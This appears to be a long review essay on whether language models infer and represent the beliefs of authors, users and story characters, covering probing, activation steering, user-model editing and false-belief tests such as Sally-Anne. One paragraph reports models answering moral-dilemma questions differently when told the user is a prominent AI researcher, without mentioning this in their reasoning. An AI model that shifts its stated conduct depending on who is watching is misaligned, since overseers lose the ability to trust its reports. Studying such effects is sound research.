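*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that the same arithmetic describes how large models take on personas. For a persona *c* and a text *x*,

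log odds of *c* given *x* = log prior odds of *c* + log [P(*x* | *c*) / P(*x* | not *c*)]

The last term is the evidence from the text. In the encyclopedia, each statement from A adds log 2 to the log odds that the author is A-type rather than O-type. On this account, changing the hidden state directly, as Andreas did, shifts the log odds by a fixed amount regardless of the text.

The toy experiment supports both claims, but it doesn't require the network to represent beliefs as beliefs. The network inferred which set an article's statements came from, and it could have learned to do the same if A-type authors wrote about cats and B-type authors about boats. The statements count as beliefs only because Andreas described the authors as believing them.

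A more demanding test is whether a model can infer an author's views on a subject that the author has not yet mentioned. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) tested this with arithmetic. Its imaginary authors write equations with made-up operators, each of which has a "true" and a "false" reading. For example, 3 ⊕ 2 might be 5 on the true reading and 1 on the false one. The researchers trained small language models on these equations, then looked at authors who had used only some of the operators in the training data.

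The models extended an author's truthfulness to new operators only if the training data contained a group of authors who were truthful about every operator. When each author was truthful about different operators, the predictions were erratic. To infer an author's view on a new subject, a model therefore needs training data in which views on different subjects are correlated. But the researchers had chosen at random which reading of each operator was "true", so the models learned that certain authors agree with one another and could not independently determine which authors were right.

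### The sentiment neuron, the beakers and Professor Smith

Andreas also drew on three earlier studies of models trained on real text. In one of them, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. That unit alone sorted film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier using all the units. When they held the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews to match, although some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences.

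Andreas says this represents an intention to express an attitude. That is a weaker claim than saying the network represents what reviewers believe, because a paid reviewer who hates a kettle can write the same glowing review as a satisfied customer. Radford and colleagues also describe the unit as following the "local sentiment" of the review, which can change while the author's opinion stays the same, as in "My old kettle was awful. This one is wonderful."

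For beliefs, Andreas relied on the beaker study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. Its probes reached 97% accuracy on text adventure games, compared with 82% for always guessing each object's most common state. The study also used activation patching on two texts that began with the same description of some beakers, one ending by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. It replaced the first text's hidden states for the second beaker with those from the other text. The resulting hidden states represented two empty beakers, which neither text describes, so the model's next instruction should not use liquid from either.

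With the edited states, 58% of the instructions from one model (BART) and 75% from the other (T5) were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 20% and 38% with the unedited states from the first text. The edit had a large effect, but Andreas overstates it in writing that the models "never" generated instructions to pour out a beaker that the researchers had edited to be empty.

The study shows that the models kept track of a described situation. This counts as tracking an author's beliefs only if we assume that the author believes what the text says. The assumption is harmless for lab instructions, where the writer knows what is in each beaker. But in the story about Australia, the text describes Perth as the capital, while the author believes it is Sydney. In the beaker texts, the description and the author's belief match, so we can't tell from them which of the two a model is tracking.

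The evidence about authors' aims came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. With a standard prompt, GPT-3 answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful, truthful expert called Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave away the answers. Andreas concludes that GPT-3 could write as an author who wanted to tell the truth.

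But TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as a truthful answer. With the Professor Smith prompt, only 21% of the answers were both truthful and informative, so most of the truthful ones were uninformative. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of prompt did not significantly change this share. GPT-3 did respond to the description of the author, but mainly by avoiding false statements, and it did not give the correct answer more often.

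Joshi and colleagues obtained larger effects by training Alpaca, an early open chatbot, on correct answers to most of the questions and testing it on the rest. Human judges rated 32% of its answers truthful before this training and 58% after. Training on incorrect answers lowered the figure to 7%. Because the questions covered unrelated topics, the researchers argue that training had strengthened a general truthful persona. Part of the gain may instead come from the style of the questions, since many rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a different collection of misconceptions, training on correct answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

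### Reading and changing a speaker's politics

More recent studies look for the author model inside larger networks. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three open models to write statements as each of 552 American politicians. They trained linear probes on individual attention heads to predict each politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale derived from voting records. In each model, the best probe's predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the true positions, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the positions.

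The models could have memorized the politicians' scores, so the researchers applied the same probes to statements from 400 news outlets. Without further training, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political slant. The researchers then added the probes' directions to the attention heads while the models wrote essays about issues such as immigration, which made the essays more liberal or more conservative, as intended. The correlation between the strength of the intervention and the essay's slant was 0.61 in one model and about 0.4 in the other two.

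This is good evidence that the models represent political perspective and use it when they write. It is less clear that they attribute that perspective to an author. When a model wrote a balanced essay on immigration, the probe's reading was liberal during the arguments in favor and conservative during the arguments against, even though the author of a balanced essay doesn't change sides halfway through. Like the sentiment neuron, these attention heads seem to follow the view the text is expressing at that point.

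The prompts also named the speaker, so the models could recall a politician's reputation without inferring anything from the text. An experiment on chatbot users suggests that the difference between recall and inference matters.

### Editing the inferred user

In a chat, the user is the author of the messages that the model responds to. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied what three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters infer about their users from conversations. The 13 attributes included income, education, political orientation and trust in AI. Their method isolates the relevant part of the hidden state:

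1. Give the model a conversation and a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. Record the probability of each answer.
2. Take the hidden state at the end of the conversation and compress it into 128 numbers.
3. Give a second copy of the same model only the question, and add the 128 numbers to its hidden state through another learned map.
4. Adjust the two maps until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the first.

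The second copy is not given the conversation, so its information about the user must come from the 128 numbers. To change an inferred income from middle to low, for example, the researchers averaged the numbers for each group and added the difference between the averages.

In Llama-3.1-8B, such edits changed 78% of the answers about the user, compared with 21% for edits based on ordinary hidden states and 13% for random ones. In the other two models, they outperformed edits based on ordinary hidden states by only 23 and 13 percentage points. The edits weren't very precise, since editing one attribute also changed 37% of the answers about the others.

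Holmov and colleagues trained the maps to influence answers to these same multiple-choice questions, which partly explains the 78%. The edits' effects on other behavior are better evidence for C2. Changing the inferred income changed a model's travel recommendations, and changing the user's inferred intent changed how often it refused requests.

The researchers also trained ordinary probes on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at an attribute. In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 (1 is perfect) on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Models may therefore represent what they are told about a person differently from what they infer. If so, experiments with named politicians or a Professor Smith are weak evidence of how models infer an author's beliefs from ordinary writing.

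### When a model doesn't use or report what it represents

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) shows that C1 can hold without C2. It compares two recommendation models that were trained differently but both hold relevant beliefs in their hidden states. Editing those beliefs changed one model's recommendations in the intended direction with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The other model's balanced accuracy was 0.52, so that model apparently made its recommendations without using the beliefs.

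A model may also fail to report what it represents about an author. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines whether models can tell if a person or an AI wrote a text. Models are poor at this when asked directly, and they wrongly give one answer more often than the other. The paper attributes this to post-training, which changes how a model turns what it represents into an answer. A model's wrong answer about an author is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about that author.

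Few such experiments cover the leading companies' models, because outside researchers rarely have access to their hidden states. Anthropic has studied its own models, and its Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research reports, describes a method that translates hidden states into written descriptions. For three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, the method revealed traits of the user such as gender. This supports C1 for a much more capable model than those in the other studies, although gender is far simpler to represent than a set of beliefs.

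Without access to a model's internals, researchers can still test whether its behavior depends on the user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, told Claude Sonnet 5 who it was talking to and asked it about choices in moral dilemmas. Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said with well-known AI researchers than with ordinary users. The effect was larger for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident with Askell than with an ordinary user. Claude's written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials. The models use information about who the user is, even where it should be irrelevant, but these results don't show that they estimate what the user believes.

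### What the model itself treats as true

Andreas doubted that a pretrained model has beliefs of its own, because its training text comes from people who contradict one another. On this view, the beliefs belong only to the authors the model imitates. But a chatbot that answers "Canberra" every time it is asked for Australia's capital seems to have a more settled view. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model has the same beliefs in separate conversations. Beliefs inferred from one conversation usually helped predict the model's behavior in another, so the model's own beliefs seem to be at least partly stable.

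They also seem to persist during role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through a substance called the ether. They used a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one 1. Even after they trained the model on 300 in-character answers, its score for the figure's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When the researchers challenged these beliefs, the model defended them only 14% of the time.

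A different kind of training, which makes a model broadly malicious, raised the scores of some false statements by 0.28, so the probe can detect a larger change. But the role and the model weren't completely separate, because false statements that the historical figure would have believed scored higher than comparable ones the figure would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be measuring how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model treats it as true.

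### Telling a user's belief from the facts

A model's own view of the facts can interfere with its ability to recognize that a user believes something false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Belief in the Machine* with a benchmark called KaBLE. In one task, a user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. In the published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when X was true to 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

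In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) argue that the models are mostly answering whether X is true, so this result may not show a serious failure to represent the user's belief. They tested ten open models on the same task with a wider range of phrases. For false claims introduced by "I believe" and similar phrases, accuracy averaged 48%. It rose to 81% when the models were told not to check the facts and fell to 37% when they were told to check them. In a sample of the models' written reasoning about false claims, accuracy was 25% where the model mainly checked the facts and 76% where it didn't.

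So most of these failures don't show that the models are unable to identify a user's belief. But the improvement may overstate how well they do it, because the correct answer to every question was "yes". An instruction that only made the models say "yes" more often would also have raised the score. Nguyen and Salim checked for this in a separate experiment, in which they reduced the models' attention to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy on whether the claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other models showed little or no consistent benefit.

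In the published KaBLE results, models released before GPT-4o in May 2024 were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, according to Nature Asia (2025). For GPT-4o and later models, the gap was still 34.3%. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X", the gap fell from 15.5% in the older models to 1.6% in the newer ones, so the newer models acknowledged other people's false beliefs almost as reliably as their true ones. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models of 2026, which may no longer have trouble acknowledging users' false beliefs either.

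## Testing whether models attribute false beliefs to characters

Most tests of belief attribution use questions about a character in a story, like Tom in the story about Australia's capital. Psychologists have for decades tested children's "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Since 2023 many researchers have given the same tests to language models.

### The Sally-Anne story

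In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child taking the test has to say where Sally will look for the marble.

The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble to the box. This is a false-belief task, a test in which the right answer depends on a character's mistaken belief rather than on the facts. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the method in 1983. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer "the basket" just by saying where the marble is. Once Anne has moved it, a child who reports the marble's location will say "the box", and only a child who considers what Sally saw has a reason to say "the basket".

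Another common version uses a container with unexpected contents. A child finds sweets in a crayon box, then has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think is there.

Psychologists usually treat passing a false-belief test as strong evidence that a child can attribute false beliefs, and so has a theory of mind. A failure is harder to interpret. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) points out that some young children who fail the usual test can pass versions that make fewer other demands on them.

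### From passing the test to attributing beliefs

For language models, the argument goes like this:

1. Answering false-belief stories correctly requires attributing a false belief to the character.
2. Some language models answer them correctly.
3. Their success has no shallower explanation.
4. These models therefore attribute false beliefs to characters.

Premise 1 comes from research on people. Premise 3 is necessary because a model may have ways of answering that a child doesn't, since it has read far more text than any child has heard, including discussions of the Sally-Anne test. According to *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025), researchers mostly attributed models' early passes to having such tests in the training data.

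### Kosinski's forty tasks

The main evidence for premise 2 comes from Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). To prevent models from recalling published stories, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, half about moved objects and half about mislabeled containers. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model then has to complete a sentence in which Sam phones a friend and says what the bag is full of.

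A model could complete the sentence correctly by repeating the label. Kosinski therefore added three control stories in which Sam's belief is true. The table shows how some simple rules would do on all four stories, next to how often GPT-4 gave the correct answer:

| Story | Correct answer | "Repeat the label" | "Name the contents" | "The character is wrong" | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
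| Sam only reads the label | chocolate | right | wrong | right | 100% |
| Sam looks inside first | popcorn | wrong | right | wrong | 88.5% |
| The label says "popcorn" | popcorn | right | right | wrong | 99.7% |
| A cousin tells Sam the truth | popcorn | wrong | right | wrong | 99.6% |

None of the rules gives the right answer for all four stories. Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in each story, which makes eight stories per task, and asked about both the actual contents and Sam's belief. A model solved a task only if it got all 16 answers right. A model choosing at random between the two foods would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

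GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compares with the performance of six-year-olds in past studies. The comparison is rough because those children took other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and smaller and older models solved none. A task counts as solved only if every answer in it is right, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still score low. If a model's mistakes were independent, solving 20% of the tasks would mean getting about 90% of the individual answers right, and solving 75% would mean about 98%.

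The controls made a large difference. In the original version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), a GPT-3 model called davinci-002 solved 70% of the tasks. After Kosinski revised the tasks and added the controls, even its successor, davinci-003, solved only 20%. A shallow rule could therefore have produced much of the early success.

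Kosinski suggests that theory of mind may have emerged in models as a byproduct of learning language. Stories often involve people who believe different things, so a model that tracks those beliefs will predict the text better. Andreas reasons similarly about authors. This argument gives a reason to expect models to attribute beliefs, but training would equally reward any shortcut that predicts the same words.

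### Transparent bags and a cat on a basket

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, attacked the claim that nothing shallower explains the passes. Ullman took two of the original stories that GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) had passed, the one about Sam's popcorn and one in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. Small changes gave the characters no reason to hold the false belief, but GPT-3.5 still attributed it to them:

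| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
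| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

GPT-3.5's errors are the opposite of a young child's. A child who fails the Sally-Anne test says the character will look where the object really is, ignoring the character's false belief. GPT-3.5 attributed a false belief to characters who could see or had been told the truth, which would be expected if it had learned that people in such stories are always mistaken.

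The last altered story is ambiguous. It says that John and Mark "don't know what happened in the room when they were away", and since Mark had already moved the cat before leaving, a reader could take this as a hint that something else happened later. Answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the story about the transparent bag ended with what Sam loves eating instead of what she believes, GPT-3.5 favored popcorn, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported a failure on this version too, but traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt. A model whose answer depends on a double space isn't reasoning very reliably about Sam, but a single wrong answer from it is also weak evidence that it can't reason about her.

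*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks. Ullman had anticipated this kind of objection with the example of a machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261. Its average is 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorized the easy answers and never learned to multiply. This is a good reason to take failures on the altered tasks seriously, although people who can multiply also make more mistakes with large numbers.

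### Where GPT-4 went wrong

GPT-4 passed Kosinski's controls far more often than GPT-3.5, but it still did poorly with transparent containers. Natalie Shapira and colleagues systematically applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) report in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* that both models were right only 18.8% of the time when the container was transparent, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

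Pi and colleagues tried to find the step at which the models failed. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They wrote versions of the stories that stated one missing step at a time, and sampled 20 answers for each of 14 stories. They ran the last two versions only on GPT-4.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
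|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognizes what it says | – | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | – | 56% |

Explaining transparency didn't help. GPT-4 improved most when the story said that Anna recognized the contents, and the weaker results in the last two rows suggest that the improvement didn't come just from adding a sentence or mentioning Anna's mind. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognizes what it holds.

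They add that modern models go beyond pattern matching but fall short of robust, humanlike theory of mind. The first claim is less secure than the second, because once the story states that Anna recognizes the ice cream, GPT-4 has almost been given her belief and only has to use it. Working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of attributing beliefs to them, and GPT-4 usually failed to do that here.

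### People also fail the altered stories

Ullman assumed that the changes would be trivial for people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. On ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-70B and people all scored near the maximum. They then gave altered stories like Ullman's to the models and to 757 people. The GPT models did poorly, as in Ullman's tests, but people also failed on half of the alterations.

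The altered stories therefore can't be a simple test of whether someone has a theory of mind, since by that measure many adults would lack one. The people and the models may have followed a familiar script or overlooked a physical detail such as transparency. Hu and colleagues note, however, that the models still did significantly worse than people.

Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, also think that altered stories can end up testing abilities other than belief attribution. A model might fail because it has lost track of a long story or misunderstood the objects in it. Written scenes have a further problem, because readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason. A child watching puppets can ignore a label on a transparent bag, but if a story says that Sam reads the label, readers may assume that it matters to what she believes.

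Strachan and colleagues found a case of the reverse problem, a high score with a shallow explanation. In one of their stories, Lisa visits Jill's new house and calls the curtains horrible, without realizing that Jill has just bought them. The test asks whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The correct answer to this type of question is "no" in every story, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "no". LLaMA2-70B did better than people, while GPT-4 did worse, usually because it answered that the story didn't say.

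The researchers then asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every answer right. They also wrote new stories in which the speaker probably did know. GPT-4 adjusted its answers, but LLaMA2-70B treated these stories much like neutral ones. LLaMA2-70B's excellent score seems to have come largely from a tendency to answer that people didn't know, while GPT-4's poor score came from caution, so neither score was a good guide to what the model could infer.

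Passing the ordinary stories may also be less of an achievement for a model than for a child. Strachan and colleagues point out that people have to set aside their own view of where the object is, which is much of what makes the task hard. A model reading about Sally's marble may have no such view to set aside. The task may therefore not require the same thing of a model as of a person, which counts against premise 1.

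### Searching for stories that models get wrong

Ullman wrote the altered stories by hand. In *Explore Theory of Mind* (2025), Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for stories that a model would get wrong. On the stories it generated, accuracy was as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Because the program selected stories for their difficulty, these figures don't measure accuracy on belief stories in general, but they show that a model could pass the classic tests and still fail on whole groups of stories about who knows what.

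These scores come from GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 (2023), and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B (both 2024), not from the leading models of late 2026. Even if newer models pass the altered stories too, these failures are still evidence that passing the classic stories didn't require a general ability to attribute beliefs.

### What 41 open models learned from text

Most of these studies tested a few commercial models whose training data are secret. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models from five families in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* to find out how much of people's performance a learner could acquire from patterns in language.

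In one of their stories, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The story ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10, the log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. Positive log odds favor the garage, where David left the wine, which is the correct answer if he was out when Marta moved it to the fridge. In a matching version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the log odds should be negative.

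The test used 12 scenarios, each in 16 versions. The versions varied whether the character saw the move, which location the story mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence said what the character "thinks" or where the character "looks". Balancing these factors prevents a model from succeeding just by repeating the last place mentioned.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. Accuracy averaged only 56.4%, where guessing would get 50%. The best models, from the OLMo 2 13B family, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one story.

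Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had a clear effect once the researchers accounted for size. The trend was uneven, as OLMo 2 13B outperformed models more than twice its size. In a separate test of seven larger models, including several with 70 billion parameters or more, the best score was 73.4%, and all seven were sensitive to what the character had seen. These results give some support to Bowman's expectation that representations of the world become more robust with scale, and more than the color studies did.

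The researchers next tested whether a model's log odds could fully account for people's answers:

1. Predict whether each person chose the old or the new location, using the model's log odds and the details of wording and order.
2. Add whether the character saw the move, and predict again.
3. Compare the two predictions. If the log odds already captured everything that mattered about the character's knowledge, the added information shouldn't help.

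For all 41 models, people's answers depended considerably more on what the character knew than the model's probabilities could explain. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics account for some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to beliefs.

The models did match people on one smaller effect, that of the verb. People were more likely to choose the old, incorrect location when the sentence said where David "thinks" the wine is than when it said where he "looks" for it. We often say that someone "thinks" something when we doubt that it is true, so the word suggests a mistake. The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Models may therefore have fully learned the connotations of "thinks" from text, but only partly learned to track who saw what.

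The conclusion about language statistics applies only to the models tested, because a larger or better-trained model might learn more from the same text. The sample also excludes the leading commercial models. The best model's log odds explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers between stories, but this figure probably understates how closely the model matched people. With 613 people and 192 versions, each version had only about three human answers, so much of the variation was due to chance. The gap in accuracy is better evidence that the models fell short of people.

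Humans also learn from far less language than these models. If people acquired their theory of mind mainly from patterns in language, one would expect the models to do better. Trott and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from contact with the world, social interaction or innate biology, but their experiment can't distinguish among these explanations.

### Playing against an opponent

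Story tests measure whether a model can make predictions about someone else. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), Matthew Riemer and colleagues call this ability literal theory of mind. They distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behavior to another agent. They argue that most benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind, and that models that predict a partner well may still respond badly to that partner.

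*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) measured behavior directly with two games. In the inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee wants to shirk only when the employer does not inspect. People and models played 150 rounds as the employee against a program that tracked their choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect theirs.

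GPT-5 earned about as much as people, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less. When the researchers asked these three models to predict the employer's choice before each move, GPT-4.1's average rose from 18.5 to 27.8 per round, matching people's average, and the other two also improved substantially.

The models' predictions suggest that the extra step did not make them think about the employer's intentions. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. DeepSeek and Gemini therefore earned more without predicting their opponent accurately. Without the extra step, DeepSeek had worked in only 1.4% of rounds, which made it easy to catch. The groups that changed their choice more often also earned more, so much of the improvement may have come from becoming less predictable.

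The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the usual names. The program played at three levels: at the lowest it didn't try to predict the player's moves, at the next it did, and at the highest it also accounted for the player predicting its moves. GPT-5 earned more than people at every level. As the opponent became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better and people did slightly worse.

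This is stronger evidence than passing the Sally-Anne test, because GPT-5 had to adapt to an opponent during the game. But the models received a written record of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. A program's choices also follow a formula, so a player good at finding patterns could beat it without attributing any beliefs to it.

Sohail and colleagues addressed this by fitting mathematical models of decision-making to the players' choices. In the inspection game, a strategy in which players consider how their own moves affect the opponent's expectations best fitted both people and GPT-5. But when the researchers simulated this strategy with GPT-5's settings, the simulated player switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5. The strategy therefore only approximates GPT-5's play, and even a close fit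 wouldn't show how a player made their choices. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2025, so the results don't cover the newest models.

### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Researchers disagree about these tests partly because they mean different things by "having a theory of mind." Hu and colleagues distinguish between whether a model gives the same answers as people about what others believe and whether it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. Both sides can be right, because most of the positive studies address the first question, while most of the negative ones, including those with altered stories, try to address the second.

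For example, an engineer could build a robot that passes the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognizes its reflection by touching a mark on its own head. The robot would only need to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Nobody would conclude that the robot recognizes itself, and researchers could still use the test on animals.

Ullman uses the same reasoning to answer Kosinski's dilemma, which is that if models pass the tests, either they have a theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people. Ullman replies that a test can be valid for children but not for models, because we know other things about how children and models work. Children hear far less language than a model is trained on, and they are less likely to have learned the answers from thousands of similar stories. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a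 theory of mind?*, recommend testing models the way researchers test animals, by ruling out simpler explanations such as learned associations one by one and building a case from several kinds of evidence.

Kosinski mentions Turing's view that the distinction makes no practical difference. That is reasonable if the aim is to build a useful assistant. But the distinction matters a great deal to the argument that passing the test shows an understanding of minds, because a model that relies on a shortcut will fail wherever the shortcut fails.

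Testing a model on more stories can make it less plausible that the model relies on a shortcut, but can't rule it out. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. Forks are usually in kitchens, so a model could correctly answer that Anne will look there without tracking her belief. Researchers can control for this by swapping the rooms, but other shortcuts may remain. Developers can also train models on a test once it is public. Hu and colleagues compare this to adding answers to a calculator's look-up table for multiplication, which raises its score without making it able to multiply.

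They recommend testing open models, which stay the same after a test becomes public, and comparing the models' scores with measured human scores instead of assuming that people answer perfectly. Researchers can also use probing and patching on open models to look for the computation itself.

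## How models store and retrieve a character's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether two small open chatbots, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, represent a character's beliefs and use them to answer questions. Later studies traced how models get from a story to an answer.

### Reading Noor's belief

The stories came from BigToM, a collection built from templates. In one of them, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. Zhu and colleagues ended each story with a statement about what the pitcher contains. They then trained linear probes on the model's attention heads to read whether the statement was true from Noor's point of view, and whether it was true for an all-knowing reader:

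| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True for Noor | True for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat milk | no | no |
| No | almond milk | no | yes |
| No | oat milk | yes | no |

In Mistral, a probe on the best attention head identified the reader's view with 97.8% accuracy, and many other heads came close. For the character's view, the best head reached 78.3%, while most were no better than chance (50%). Another probe identified the right row of the table with at most 79.0% accuracy (chance is 25%).

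The score for picking the row is the weakest evidence that the model works out Noor's belief, although it looks the most impressive. Each row is a different combination of two facts, whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement matches what is really in the pitcher. If a head stored only these two facts, a probe could find the right row even if the model never put them together.

A linear probe for Noor's view alone can't succeed this way. The statement is true for Noor if both facts hold or if neither does, and no weighted sum of the two facts picks out exactly those cases. At best, such a probe gets three of the four rows right, or 75%, with 100% on one version of the story and 50% on the other. Mistral's best head scored 81% when the character saw the change and 76% when the character missed it. Overall that is only slightly better than 75%, but the similar scores on the two versions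 suggest that the head combined the two facts into something like the character's belief.

### Changing the answer

Mistral's own answers made little use of this information. It answered 95% of the questions correctly when the character saw the change, but only 33% when the character missed it. Zhu and colleagues tried to shift the answers by pushing the most informative heads along a direction taken from one of the probes:

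new output of the head = old output + *α* × *σ* × direction

Here *σ* is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and *α* sets the strength of the push. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Direction of the push | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral | random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
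| Mistral | true for the character | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral | true for the character, false in fact | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek | none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek | random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek | true for the character | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| DeepSeek | true for the character, false in fact | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Pushing toward "true for the character, false in fact" doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs, but it also made Mistral attribute false beliefs to some characters who had seen everything. However, Mistral also got both versions of a story right almost twice as often as before. That requires answering the two versions differently, so a general bias toward false beliefs can't explain the whole improvement. DeepSeek improved on one version but got worse on the other, and the share of stories with both versions right hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the push improves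 reasoning about beliefs therefore holds for Mistral but not really for DeepSeek.

The direction used to read the character's view had almost no effect on either model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal for the reader's view outweighed it. Another possible reason is that this direction represents "the statement is true for Noor", whatever the statement is, so it favors neither oat milk nor almond milk.

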